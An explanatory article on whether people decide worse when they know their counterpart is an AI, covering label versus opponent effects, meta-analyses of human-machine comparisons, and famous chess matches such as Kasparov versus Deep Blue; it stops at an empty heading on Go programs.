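# Do people decide worse when they know their counterpart is an AI?

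## What it means to decide worse against an AI

A chess player learns that their online opponent is an engine, a program that calculates chess moves, and makes more mistakes than usual. Good engines are much stronger than any human, so the mistakes may simply reflect the harder problems the player faced. But knowing that the opponent was an engine may also have contributed to the mistakes, perhaps because the player stopped trying or began to see traps in ordinary moves. The question is whether knowing that the other party is a machine makes people decide worse, apart from anything the machine does.

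This question comes up whenever people knowingly bargain with an AI system, work in a team with one, or check its output before anyone acts on it. The word *counterpart* covers the other party in all of these cases. In the European Union, the AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, so many will know this whether or not it helps them. Research is plentiful but scattered across disciplines. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found 162 studies that compare how people respond to a machine and to a human in the same role.

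### The label and the opponent

Replacing a human counterpart with a machine can change a person's behaviour in two ways. The *label effect* is the change caused by what the person is told about the counterpart, when the counterpart's actual behaviour stays the same. The *opponent effect* is the change caused by how the counterpart actually behaves, whatever the person has been told ("opponent" here includes partners). Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, make the same distinction but call the label effect an "information effect". The distinction matters in practice, they argue, because an opponent effect is specific to one system and may not carry over to the next, whereas a label effect depends on the description, which an organisation can choose whatever system it uses.

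A comparison of games against people with games against machines mixes the two, as some invented numbers show. The numbers are in *centipawn loss*, which is how much worse a chess move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. A lower average means better play.

| What the website announces | Who actually plays | Average centipawn loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 40 |
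| Human | Engine | 52 |
| Engine | Engine | 58 |

Ordinary game records would contain only the averages of 40 and 58, because most websites tell the truth about who is playing. Knowing that the opponent is an engine explains only part of the gap of 18 between them. Players who faced an engine but believed it was a person averaged 52, so the engine's play accounts for 12 of the 18 (52 minus 40), which is the opponent effect. The announcement accounts for the other 6 (58 minus 52), which is the label effect.

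The table leaves out games in which the website announces a human opponent as an engine. If the average there were 46, the announcement would worsen the player's average by 6 against either kind of opponent, and the effects of the label and the opponent would add up. If it were 41, the announcement would worsen the average by 1 against a human and by 6 against an engine. The size of the label effect would then depend on the opponent, and the announcement would do harm mainly when the play on the board seemed to confirm it.

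An experiment with a *crossed design* varies what people are told about their partner separately from who or what the partner is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues used this design in their 2019 paper *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, which covered all four combinations. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The partner was either a person or a bot running a learning algorithm, and about half of the participants received false information about which it was. Participants who faced bots cooperated somewhat more often (46%) than those who faced people (41%), but being told that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage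 points. These effects offset each other when participants were told the truth, so a study with only honest descriptions would have shown less cooperation with bots at first and no real difference by the end.

A fully crossed design pairs every description of the opponent with every actual opponent, so it requires lying to some participants. Ferraz and Houf used a crossed design in a live auction but avoided lying by leaving out every combination that would have made a description false and adding vaguer descriptions that were true. For example, participants who were told that their opponent was equally likely to be a human or an AI could face either one without being deceived.

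Simpler designs can answer part of the question. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) used only human players and labelled some of them as AI, which isolates the label effect but doesn't show how real machines bargain. A *matched comparison* uses a human and a machine that perform the task equally well, and Zhou and colleagues included only studies that did this. In one, a robot and a person used the same script to give feedback on a speech, and the person practised to match the robot's pacing. Matching removes most of the opponent effect, although differences in voice and appearance often remain. Across such studies, the average difference in people's task performance was close to zero, but the meaning of that result depends on what counted as "performance".

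### Worse by which yardstick

Chess provides the most exact measure of decision quality, which is how far a move falls short of the best one. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), the engine's best move for Black is knight to b4, which would leave White ahead by 0.95 pawns. Black instead captures on b2 with the queen, which leaves White ahead by 1.14 pawns. Black's move therefore loses 0.19 pawns, or 19 centipawns. A player's average centipawn loss is the average of these losses over a game.

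This measures distance from very strong play, which is easy to confuse with difference from a machine. Strittmatter and colleagues also compared professional players with an engine limited to roughly human strength. Players who moved quickly departed from that engine's standard more often, yet their moves were better on average, as rated by the full-strength engine.

Centipawn loss has weaknesses of its own. Ismail (2023) points out in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* that the same loss has a different meaning in an equal position than in one that is already winning. The evaluations also assume that both sides will continue to play like the engine. Barthelemy (2025) showed in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that two positions with the same evaluation can differ greatly in difficulty, because most players struggle when the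 best line offers several viable alternatives at each step and cope better when the moves are forced. An opponent who steers the game into difficult positions will therefore raise a player's centipawn loss even if the player is thinking as well as ever.

In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) tried to remove this problem from games between humans. They studied more than two million moves from elite tournaments and used a neural network to estimate how complex each position was. Players facing a dominant champion such as Bobby Fischer or Magnus Carlsen made more mistakes than expected, even in games of similar complexity. Bilen and Matros attributed this to intimidation and to choking, which means performing below one's ability under pressure. That is plausible, but the players knew whom they were facing, so the study can't separate the effect of the champion's reputation from the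 effect of any feature of the champion's play that the complexity measure missed. A large skill gap can evidently hurt people's play even against another human, and a study of engines has to allow for that.

A second measure is the person's own payoff against the counterpart they actually faced, which can rank players differently than distance from the best move does. Ismail calculated how many points per game grandmasters should be expected to lose through inaccurate moves. The figure was 0.75 for Fischer and 0.66 for Carlsen, so Carlsen played closer to the engine's choices. But the two were level on a score that also takes game results into account, because Fischer's less exact moves seem to have drawn more errors from his opponents. The same moves would presumably draw fewer errors from an engine and so hurt his results.

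The words "actually faced" matter most when the label is false. A player who is told the opponent is an engine, and so settles for a cautious draw against what is really a weak human, gives up half a point but has responded sensibly to the information given. Part of any loss in a deceptive experiment may likewise come from believing the experimenter.

Where the players' interests overlap, a decision can also be judged by the joint payoff, which is the total they all earn. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator then raises the defector's own payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 5. Over many rounds, the two payoffs tend to conflict less because the other player can retaliate. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues,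 people who cooperated more also earned more for themselves, both with bots (a correlation of 0.58) and with humans (0.52).

People who check AI output need another standard, which is how often their judgements match a known right answer. They include *overseers*, who are responsible for checking, judging or stopping an AI system, and *adjudicators*, who are overseers that decide which of several claims is right. Accuracy alone can still mislead. Suppose an AI system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts everything is accurate 90% of the time. A suspicious reviewer who catches all 10 errors but also rejects 15 right answers is accurate only 85% of the time, but is the better reviewer if a missed error does enough harm.

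### Why a label might change decisions

The most obvious way people might decide worse against an AI is by making less effort. A player who regards the game as lost will think for less time, miss moves that were within reach and resign early. *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) reports a small effect of this kind. Sixty people counted letters beside a robotic arm that did the same job, and each point the robot scored cut the person's chance of a prize by one percentage point. The person's own score fell by 0.043 for each extra robot point, or about one point for every 23. The theory behind the experiment is that people work partly to avoid disappointment, and someone with a poor chance of winning has less disappointment to avoid. The drop disappeared among another sixty people, for whom the robot's points *raised*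 the chance of a prize. Everyone worked beside the same robot and nobody worked beside a human, so this is an effect of having an opponent, not of the opponent being a machine.

Simply telling people that they face an AI can also reduce their effort. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity, telling them that either an AI or a group of people would evaluate the messages. Volunteers with little commitment to the cause spent 11–14% less effort when they expected an AI evaluator, while committed volunteers showed no change. The less committed volunteers saw less point in writing a good message because they doubted that an AI could recognise one, and awe of the AI played little part. Spending longer on a message was associated with only slightly higher quality, a rise of 0.08 standard deviations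 for an extra 162 seconds. *Individuals expend more effort to compete against robots than humans*, by Timmerman, Hsieh and colleagues, found the opposite effect on effort in a small online experiment (48 people) whose participants had first watched humans and robots compete.

People may instead overestimate the machine. They would then mistake its routine moves for deep ones, decline a sound sacrifice because they assume the machine has seen further, or accept its claims without checking. Thinking time could help to distinguish this from lost effort, since an overawed player may think for longer and then choose timidly. Ferraz and Houf suggest a related possibility, that people who believe a machine plays optimally may think it futile to push for an advantage. People do not seem to overrate machines in general, though. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated machines as *less* competent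 than humans who performed equally well. The difference was −0.457 in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two group averages in standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Still, chess engines have a reputation that laboratory robots lack, and overrating could be common in fields where machines are famous for winning.

A person may also care less about a machine's interests. This predicts less sharing and less cooperation, and the evidence for it is good. Zhou and colleagues put the reduction in helpful and generous behaviour at 0.648. Whether that counts as deciding worse depends on the measure. In a dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, a player who gives the machine nothing maximises their own payoff. In other games, caring less can lower the players' joint payoff, and in repeated games where the machine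 can retaliate, it can lower the player's own. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so indifference to the opponent's interests gives no reason to play badly. If people played worse when told their opponent was an AI, that would need another explanation.

People can cooperate less with a machine because they don't consider what it wants or how it will react. This is easy to mistake for indifference, which can also reduce cooperation. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* (2018), people cooperated less with a computer than with a human partner, and some explained afterwards that they had thought the computer responded at random and that they couldn't influence it. In fact, it copied the player's last move (tit-for-tat) in 80% of the trials. A player who believes the responses are random has no reason to cooperate, and does worse as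 a result. *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people gave and interpreted spatial directions more egocentrically when their partner was a computer. Zhou and colleagues also found that people attribute much less capacity for intentional action to machines (−0.705).

However, people's beliefs about a partner's mind may not change how they act. The twenty participants in *Can Machines Think?* (2008) attributed more intelligence to game partners that appeared more human, but their choices and reaction times were much the same with every partner.

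Finally, people who know they face an AI may look for its weaknesses, in which case they should decide better. A player told that the opponent is an engine can recall what engines do badly, or probe for a fixed rule and exploit it. The gain should appear in the player's own payoff. Centipawn loss might even rise, because a move that exploits one program's flaw may not be the move that another engine ranks first. The bidding agents that Ferraz and Houf built had a fixed rule that people could exploit. They never gave up a round when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round from them only by raising a bid that was already in the lead. Knowing that the counterpart is an AI only prompts people to look for such a rule, and finding it takes experience with the particular system. What a person learns about one system may be useless against the next.

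## The average result across matched comparisons

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, averaged results across many matched comparisons and found almost no difference in how well people performed. If knowing that the counterpart is a machine generally made people decide worse, this average should show it. The averages given here are from the 2025 preprint; the version published in May 2026 covers the same studies and reaches the same conclusion.

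Zhou and colleagues searched four databases in February 2024 for peer-reviewed papers in English published since 2000. After screening 11,456 records and reading 815 articles in full, they kept 162 studies. They left 16 of these out of the averages because too few other studies had measured the same responses. The remaining 146 supplied 468 results, which they sorted into 23 kinds of response, such as trust, generosity and task performance, and averaged each kind separately. An earlier meta-analysis had combined feelings, physiological readings and task performance into a single measure of "social influence", so its average can't show whether people decide worse or only feel differently.

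Every study in the review was a matched comparison, so none set a slow robot against a quick human partner. In some studies a hidden person operated the machine (a "Wizard of Oz" design), in others a program played the part of a supposed human, and in others participants only imagined the encounter from a written description. Where voice and appearance also matched, the partners differed only in what participants believed about them, so the comparison isolates the label effect.

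### An average close to zero

"Objective task performance" in the review means anything an experimenter can score, such as accuracy or response time. Across 23 studies, performance with a machine differed from performance with a human by a Hedges' g of 0.008. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is less than a tenth of a point.

This figure is an average of the g values from each comparison, with more weight given to the more precise ones, which usually come from larger samples. The true effect probably differs between experiments, so Zhou and colleagues used a random-effects model, which estimates the average of those effects. The 23 studies supplied 38 results because some measured performance in more than one way. Results from the same study are likely to resemble each other, and the model accounted for this so that a study with six measures would not count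 almost as much as six studies.

The 95% interval around the average runs from −0.10 to 0.12, which means, roughly, that the data are compatible with any average effect in that range. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, people could score one point lower on average when they face an AI, but probably not two.

An interval that includes zero may mean there is no effect, or that there is too little data to detect one. To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It was 0.062, so the data were about 16 times as probable if the average effect was exactly zero as if it was not (1/0.062 ≈ 16). Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the odds at about 16 to 1 in favor of no average difference.

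The Bayes factor, however, depends on which nonzero effects are compared with zero. Zhou and colleagues used a standard assumption that a nonzero effect has a 50% chance of being larger than 0.71 in either direction. A result near zero is strong evidence against effects that large, but weak evidence against very small ones. By a rough calculation from the same average and its margin of error, the data are only about 1.8 times as probable if the true average is zero as they are if it is a loss of 0.05. The studies therefore give good reason to reject a general loss as large as 0.2, which researchers call small, but little reason to reject a very slight one.

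An average near zero can also result from losses in some tasks and gains in others. The usual test for this is Cochran's Q, which measures how widely the results scatter around their average. If all 38 results shared one true effect, sampling error alone would produce a Q of about 37. The actual Q was 70.6, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. I-squared estimates the share of the scatter that comes from differences between true effects. It was 46%, close to the 50% that researchers conventionally call moderate.

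I-squared doesn't measure how large those differences are, but we can roughly estimate their size. The median study in the review had about 116 participants. If the performance studies were typically that size and split participants evenly between a human and a machine partner, an I-squared of 46% would imply that the true standardized effects have a standard deviation of about 0.17. Most of them would then lie between about -0.33 and 0.33. On these assumptions, knowing that the partner is a machine could cause a real loss in performance on some tasks and a real gain on others.

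Zhou and colleagues looked for features that might explain why results differed between tasks, including whether the encounter was cooperative or competitive, whether the machine was a physical robot, and the participants' age and sex. They tested the features one at a time and counted a feature as robust only if it was statistically significant and had a Bayes factor above 3. No feature met this standard for task performance, so the variation remains unexplained. With only 23 studies, though, the tests could easily have missed a real pattern.

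### Less generous, but not less accurate

Several other responses did change. In the table, a negative g means people scored lower with the machine, and the last column restates the Bayes factor as odds.

| Response | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% interval | What the Bayes factor favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective task performance | 23 | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 | No difference, 16 to 1 |
| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | No difference, 13 to 1 |
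| Strategic economic behaviour | 13 | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | No difference, 4 to 1 |
| Moral engagement | 8 | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | A difference, about 1,700 to 1 |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | A difference, about 10,000 to 1 |
| Prosocial behaviour | 9 | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | A difference, about 6,000 to 1 |

The drop in prosocial (helpful and generous) behaviour was the largest in the table, and it was consistent, with results varying little more than expected by chance. People shared less with machines in dictator games, and sharing less costs the player nothing. They also adapted less to a machine's point of view in joint tasks, which could lower the joint payoff. Moral engagement covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt, and a person can feel less guilty towards a machine without choosing worse.

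Behavioural trust, which means taking a risk on a partner or relying on one when the outcome is uncertain, is more directly relevant to decisions. People showed about as much of it towards machines as towards humans, even though they rated the machines as less competent. Relying equally on equally good partners is sensible, so people's behaviour was sounder than their ratings.

The figure for strategic economic behaviour is harder to interpret. It covers choices in economic games, where players anticipate and respond to each other, and these choices can't be ranked from worse to better on a common scale. If people become more cautious in one game and more aggressive in another, the two effects may cancel out in the average. The average of −0.086 therefore doesn't show that people earned less against machines, and they may have played differently against them even though it is close to zero.

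The label may also explain less of machines' low competence ratings than the average suggests. The gap was −0.614 when the machine looked different from the human, but only −0.170, with an interval that included zero, when the two looked the same. Likeability ratings followed the same pattern (−0.539 and −0.062). These comparisons are between different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways, but they suggest that much of the low opinion comes from how machines look. Imagined encounters may also exaggerate differences. People who only imagined dealing with a machine held it much less responsible for outcomes than a human (−0.630), but in live encounters the gap was small and not statistically significant (−0.188). However, the imagined encounters were all online and the live ones all in laboratories, so the setting might be the cause.

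### Which machines and tasks the average covers

Matching makes the comparison fair, but it also excludes any machine that is much better than the human it replaces. The average therefore can't show whether people play worse because they know they face a far stronger opponent, as experts did in the famous matches against machines. If people give up or get intimidated only when they think a machine is unbeatable, matched studies would miss most of the effect.

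The machines in the review are also old by current standards. The pooled studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and most used simple rules, older forms of machine learning or a hidden human operator. Zhou and colleagues found some studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but none met their criteria. People may react differently to newer systems. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), for example, facing an AI partner led people to make decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games tested.

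The kinds of tasks studied also limit what the average can show. Many of the encounters in the review were social, such as conversations, tutoring sessions and customer service, and few resembled a long contest that demands concentration. Most were single meetings between two parties, in a laboratory or online, so people had little time to discover a machine's weaknesses or to become discouraged by losing to it repeatedly.

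### More selfish and more rational

March (2019) reached a seemingly different conclusion in an earlier review, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. After surveying 90 economic experiments in which people interacted with computer players, March concluded that people act more selfishly and more rationally when computers are present. The review later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (March, 2021).

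"More rational" here means closer to equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In public good games, for example, each player can keep their money or pay some into a shared fund that benefits everyone. A player who cares only about their own earnings should pay in nothing, but people usually pay in something. They typically contribute about half as much when the other players are computers. That would lower the group's total earnings if the other players were people, but the computers' earnings usually go to no one, so nobody else loses. In one experiment where other participants received the computers' earnings, contributions rose.

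Both reviews found that people are more selfish with machines, and Zhou and colleagues say their findings reinforce that conclusion. The reviews appear to conflict over rationality, since Zhou and colleagues found little average change in strategic behaviour.

Much of this apparent conflict comes from the design of the experiments in March's survey. About half of them used computers that played an equilibrium strategy, which humans often don't, so the opponent's behaviour changed along with its identity. Most experimenters also explained in detail how the computer would play, which removed strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do. In one experimental asset market, prices strayed half as far from the asset's true value when a trader knew that all the others were computers following the equilibrium strategy. That trader didn't have to guess whether someone else would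 overpay. The improvement comes from knowing how the computers will behave, which people wouldn't learn from being told only that the other party is "an AI".

March also covers experiments closer to a matched comparison, in which computers repeated the choices that people had made in earlier sessions. Behaviour still generally moved towards equilibrium. But these computers could not react to what the player did, and experimenters often told participants that the computers were copying earlier players. A player who knows this has no reason to reward or punish the computer, which may be why their behaviour changes. However, in one large market experiment, people behaved no differently with 39 computers that imitated earlier participants than with 39 people.

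One result in the survey isolates a label effect and points towards better decisions. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) ran asset markets made up entirely of people, and price bubbles were smaller when traders were unsure whether computers were taking part. The survey contains little other evidence of this kind because March excluded experiments that deceived their participants. It also doesn't calculate a pooled effect, and only 54 of the 90 studies compared people's behaviour with and without computers. March's conclusion is a judgement about the general direction of the findings, so it can't be compared with the −0.086 as an alternative estimate.

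Experience with a machine can also matter. In repeated games, often of 100 rounds or more, people learned to exploit computers that played badly, and even some that adapted to them, despite having little information about the program. But sophisticated trading programs outperformed people in some markets.

### Enjoyment and motivation

People may care less about a game when they play against a machine, even if they perform equally well on average, and that could hurt them when a task is long or unrewarding. Ito's *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of enjoyment in competitive games and pooled 25 results from nine of them. Enjoyment scores were 0.631 higher against human opponents (interval 0.319 to 0.943). This average combines motivation with how pleasant and exciting people found the game, including signs of excitement such as heart rate. For motivation alone, the difference was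 0.436.

The overall figure probably overstates the label's effect. Fourteen of the 25 results, including the largest, come from two studies in which players actually faced a person in one condition and a computer in the other, so those differences could reflect how the opponents played. In studies that changed only the description of the opponent, the results for motivation ranged from −0.05 to 0.61. Four of these measure whether players chose to challenge the same opponent again, which is probably the best sign of whether they had lost interest. One showed a clear preference for human opponents (0.59), but the other three were between −0.05 and 0.19.

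Zhou and colleagues found a pattern that seems to point the other way. When the two sides opposed each other, people were more satisfied with machines than with humans, by 0.493 across six studies. In their review, satisfaction means how well an encounter met a person's needs and expectations, not how much the person enjoyed it. A player might find a computer dull but be less bothered by losing to it than by losing to a person.

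Ito excluded measures of performance, so the review can't show whether players who enjoyed a game less also played it worse. Zhou and colleagues report two self-rated measures that are closer to performance. People felt about as engaged with a machine as with a human (−0.063 across ten studies), and the effort they thought they had made didn't clearly differ (−0.157 across five studies). But the interval for effort runs from −0.54 to 0.23, so a moderate drop remains possible.

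## Famous matches between experts and machines

Public matches between champions and programs show how experts behave against a machine that may well be the stronger player, but each match is only a single case. The most debated is the chess match that world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. Kasparov resigned the second of the six games in a position he could probably have drawn, and many people have concluded that he did so because his opponent was a machine.

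### The resignation in game 2

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996 and had just won game 1 of the rematch. In game 2 he played black and steered for a closed position, where locked pawns leave little to calculate, because programs were thought to play such positions badly. This time the plan failed. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), he made no obvious error but played passively and never had any counterplay. At move 36 Deep Blue could have gone after two pawns with its queen, but that would have let Kasparov's pieces become active. Most programs of the time would have taken the pawns, according to the grandmaster John Nunn, whose notes are reprinted in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014). Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put its bishop on e4, which left Kasparov with little to do but wait.

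Deep Blue's last move was 45.Ra6, which brought a rook to a6 to attack Kasparov's queen. Exchanging queens looked forced, and it loses, because White recaptures with a pawn that will soon cost Black a piece. Kasparov resigned. Within hours, other people had found a better defence:

1. Black plays 45...Qe3. The queen escapes into White's half of the board but leaves Black's bishop on d6 undefended.
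2. White takes the bishop (46.Qxd6) and now attacks Black's rook as well.
3. Black moves the rook to e8, where it helps to shield the king. Black's queen is attacking White's remaining bishop, and White's king has little cover.
4. If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, Black checks the king on c1, then on d2, and can go on checking forever, which makes the game a draw. White can try 47.h4 first, to give the king more room, but 47...h5 still holds.

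Hartston (1997) reported in *Chess* that IBM's team gave Deep Blue the move 45...Qe3, and that after several minutes it evaluated the position as a draw. Deep Blue had made the mistake that allowed the draw one move earlier, when it moved its king to f1. Nunn's notes show a win for White if the king goes to h1 instead. Some doubt remains about the final position, which contributors to a computer-chess forum were still debating in 2017. That year, MikeGL posted engine analysis in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)* in which Black survives one of White's most dangerous attempts to win.

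Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. If Kasparov had drawn game 2 instead of resigning, and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3.

### Did he assume the machine had seen everything?

In an interview for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, suggested that Kasparov overestimated the program and assumed it couldn't have made a mistake that allowed a draw. Campbell said this was only a theory and he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard gave Foo much the same account. He said that a player facing a human thinks the opponent may have miscalculated and tries the move anyway, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

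If Kasparov resigned game 2 because he assumed Deep Blue would not have overlooked a draw, then he would have played on from the same position against a person, and he resigned because he knew his opponent was a machine. The assumption had some basis. Müller and Schaeffer explain in *Man Versus Machine* (2018) that a program that searches eight ply (four moves by each side) will not make a blunder that shows up within those moves. A player who thinks he sees a quick escape should therefore suspect that he has missed something. But according to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line in game 2 was slightly longer than Deep Blue could search, so the program's calculation deserved less trust than usual in that position.

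A simpler explanation is that the draw was very hard to find. When Kasparov's team told him about it at lunch the next day, he thought for five minutes before he accepted that he had missed it. He had been losing for hours, and The Independent's *Chess* column attributed the oversight to demoralisation, which a human opponent can also cause. If Kasparov never considered 45...Qe3, faith in the machine could only have mattered by discouraging him from looking for it.

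Any awe Kasparov felt also seems to have come as much from Deep Blue's moves as from knowing it was a computer. Schaeffer and Plaat write that before the match he refused to believe it could play much better than the programs sold in shops. Greengard recalled that Kasparov set a trap that computers had always fallen for, and was badly disoriented when Deep Blue avoided it. Kasparov had expected a computer to calculate perfectly and plan badly. After Game 2 he no longer believed that Deep Blue planned badly, but he still believed that it calculated perfectly. On this reading, knowing that his opponent was a computer hurt him only in combination with its unexpectedly strong play. A single game can't detect that kind of interaction, but an experiment can if it separately varies what players are told about their opponent and how well the opponent plays.

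Kasparov's play after game 2 is poor evidence of how people decide when they know their counterpart is an AI, because it is unclear whether he believed he was facing a machine. He suggested publicly that humans might have chosen some of the moves, since he couldn't see how a program that found the bishop move to e4 could miss the draw. Part of his camp's suspicion came from a pause of about fifteen minutes, when Deep Blue normally took three or four. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, in *A new era*, place the pause at move 35. Schaeffer and Plaat place it at the bishop move and give the ordinary explanation that deeper search had lowered the score of the program's first choice, so it spent longer looking for an alternative.

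### The faulty move in game 1

A software bug may also have unsettled Kasparov. Near the end of game 1, which Deep Blue was losing, the program was working on a move that would have prolonged the game. According to Campbell, a bug made it switch at the last second to a random move, which was very bad. Deep Blue played this move, rook to d1, as its 44th, and the game ended after Kasparov's reply. The statistician Nate Silver, who published Campbell's account in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and was still shaken by it in game 2.

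Some retellings place the bug in the wrong game. Finley, writing for *Wired* in 2012, linked it to a refined defensive move that made Kasparov suspect human help, but Deep Blue played that move in game 2. The two games are easy to confuse, partly because Deep Blue's 44th move was a mistake in both. The refined move can't have been the random one, since it came from an unusually long search. IBM had also fixed the bug before game 2, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

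The evidence that the faulty move affected Kasparov is thin. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. Kasparov, in a reply passed on by Greengard, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. His denial isn't decisive, because few champions would want to admit that a bug had unnerved them, but his behaviour is consistent with it. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1, in which the machine had played just as he expected. The next day he chose an opening that relied on the machine being weak at long-term planning, which he would be unlikely to do if he had just concluded that it had a superior intelligence.

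### Kramnik's blunders against Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from Kasparov in 2000, made an even more startling mistake in November 2006 against Deep Fritz, a commercial program. In the second game of their match, he moved his queen to e3, offering to exchange queens. Fritz then checkmated him in one move, a threat beginners learn to look for. Kramnik said afterwards that he had checked the line repeatedly over several moves, hadn't felt tired and couldn't explain the mistake.

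The machine's identity probably doesn't explain why Kramnik missed the mate. If he had overrated Fritz's calculation, he would have looked harder for threats, and if he had given up, he wouldn't have kept rechecking. The mate's unusual pattern is a more likely cause. Fritz's queen landed on h7, next to Kramnik's king, protected by a knight that had captured a rook on f8 just one move earlier. Knights rarely stand on f8, so even a grandmaster has little practice spotting this pattern.

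Kramnik's first match with Deep Fritz, in 2002, is more like Kasparov's case. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he recalls starting with two wins and two draws, then blundering a piece in game 5. In game 6, while still a point ahead, he sacrificed a piece for an attack. This was risky because programs are at their best when defending against direct threats, so he seems to have made too little use of knowing that his opponent was a machine. He then resigned a position that later analysis suggested he might have drawn. Two world champions therefore gave up too early against machines, which may suggest that knowing their opponent was a machine made their decisions worse. But strong players have also resigned drawn positions, and even winning ones, against each other, and two famous examples can't show whether they do so more often against machines.

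### Anti-computer chess

For years, knowing that the opponent was a program was an advantage. Müller and Schaeffer list weaknesses that programs of the 1980s and 1990s shared. The programs tended to take pawns at the expense of their position, failed to detect that a piece was permanently trapped, and often weakened themselves in quiet positions that required a plan. A human could aim for those situations, as Kasparov did in a 1985 exhibition where he played 32 computers and won every game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls getting into trouble in one of the games and escaping by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused.

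David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title, has the best record of this kind. He played in the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where every game set a human against a program. In 1990 he won four games and lost two. In 1992 and 1993, when he was almost seventy, he scored 11½ points out of 12. He would give up a pawn to raise the program's evaluation of its own position, which led it to make overoptimistic moves while he attacked its king. He lost to a program called Hitech in 1990 but beat it in 1993.

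Bronstein's improvement looks like learning, but part of it could be luck, since he played only six games a year against a changing set of programs. Müller and Schaeffer say the tournaments were not a valid experiment, for much the same reason. They also give a counterexample from 1995, when Zsuzsa Polgar tried a standard strategy against computers, simplifying into an endgame and waiting for a mistake, and the program MChess Pro outplayed her.

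Kasparov's two matches with Deep Blue show how quickly knowledge of how a computer plays can go out of date. In his *Time* essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he explained that he won in 1996 by giving the computer nothing concrete to aim at, and that he could work out its priorities while it couldn't work out his. He prepared for the 1997 match with a similar approach. He wrote afterwards, in a passage that Schaeffer and Plaat quote, that the conventional strategy against computers had worked perfectly in game 1 but not in any later game. IBM had spent the year between the matches improving Deep Blue's play in positions where computers were known to be weak.

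As part of this strategy, Kasparov chose openings that he rarely played against people, and Schaeffer and Plaat think he handicapped himself by avoiding the positions he knew best. This is better evidence of a label effect than his resignation in game 2, because he said himself that he had based his preparation on the opponent being a computer.

Kasparov's collapse in game 6 may have the same cause. With the match level, he played 7...h6, a pawn move that allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, and lost in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat believe he played two familiar moves in the wrong order. In a later account, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov said he knew the sacrifice was strong but expected the machine to retreat, because machines don't give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue sacrificed at once, and Kasparov concluded that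 its team had put the move into its library of prepared openings. If this is true, he lost the deciding game because of a belief about computers in general, but this explanation is also more flattering to him than a slip. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, notes that he and Kasparov had condemned the same pawn move in a 1989 reference book, so Kasparov had reason to know the danger.

Discouragement probably also played a part. Seirawan reports in *1997 Rematch* that Kasparov told his trainers after game 5 that the match was over, and said at the final press conference that he hadn't felt like playing and had been scared. Seirawan, who was commentating, thought Kasparov could still exploit how the machine played. At move 11, Seirawan would have made a quiet pawn move and invited Deep Blue to win Kasparov's queen for a rook and bishop. A program of that time would probably have valued the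 trade highly, even though it would have eased Kasparov's position. Kasparov, by then disgusted with his game, opened the position instead, which suited the computer.

Anti-computer play of this kind stopped working as engines improved. Kramnik says humans lost any chance of beating the top programs around 2010. People now get an even game against the strongest engines mostly in odds games, where the engine starts without one or more pieces.

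### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

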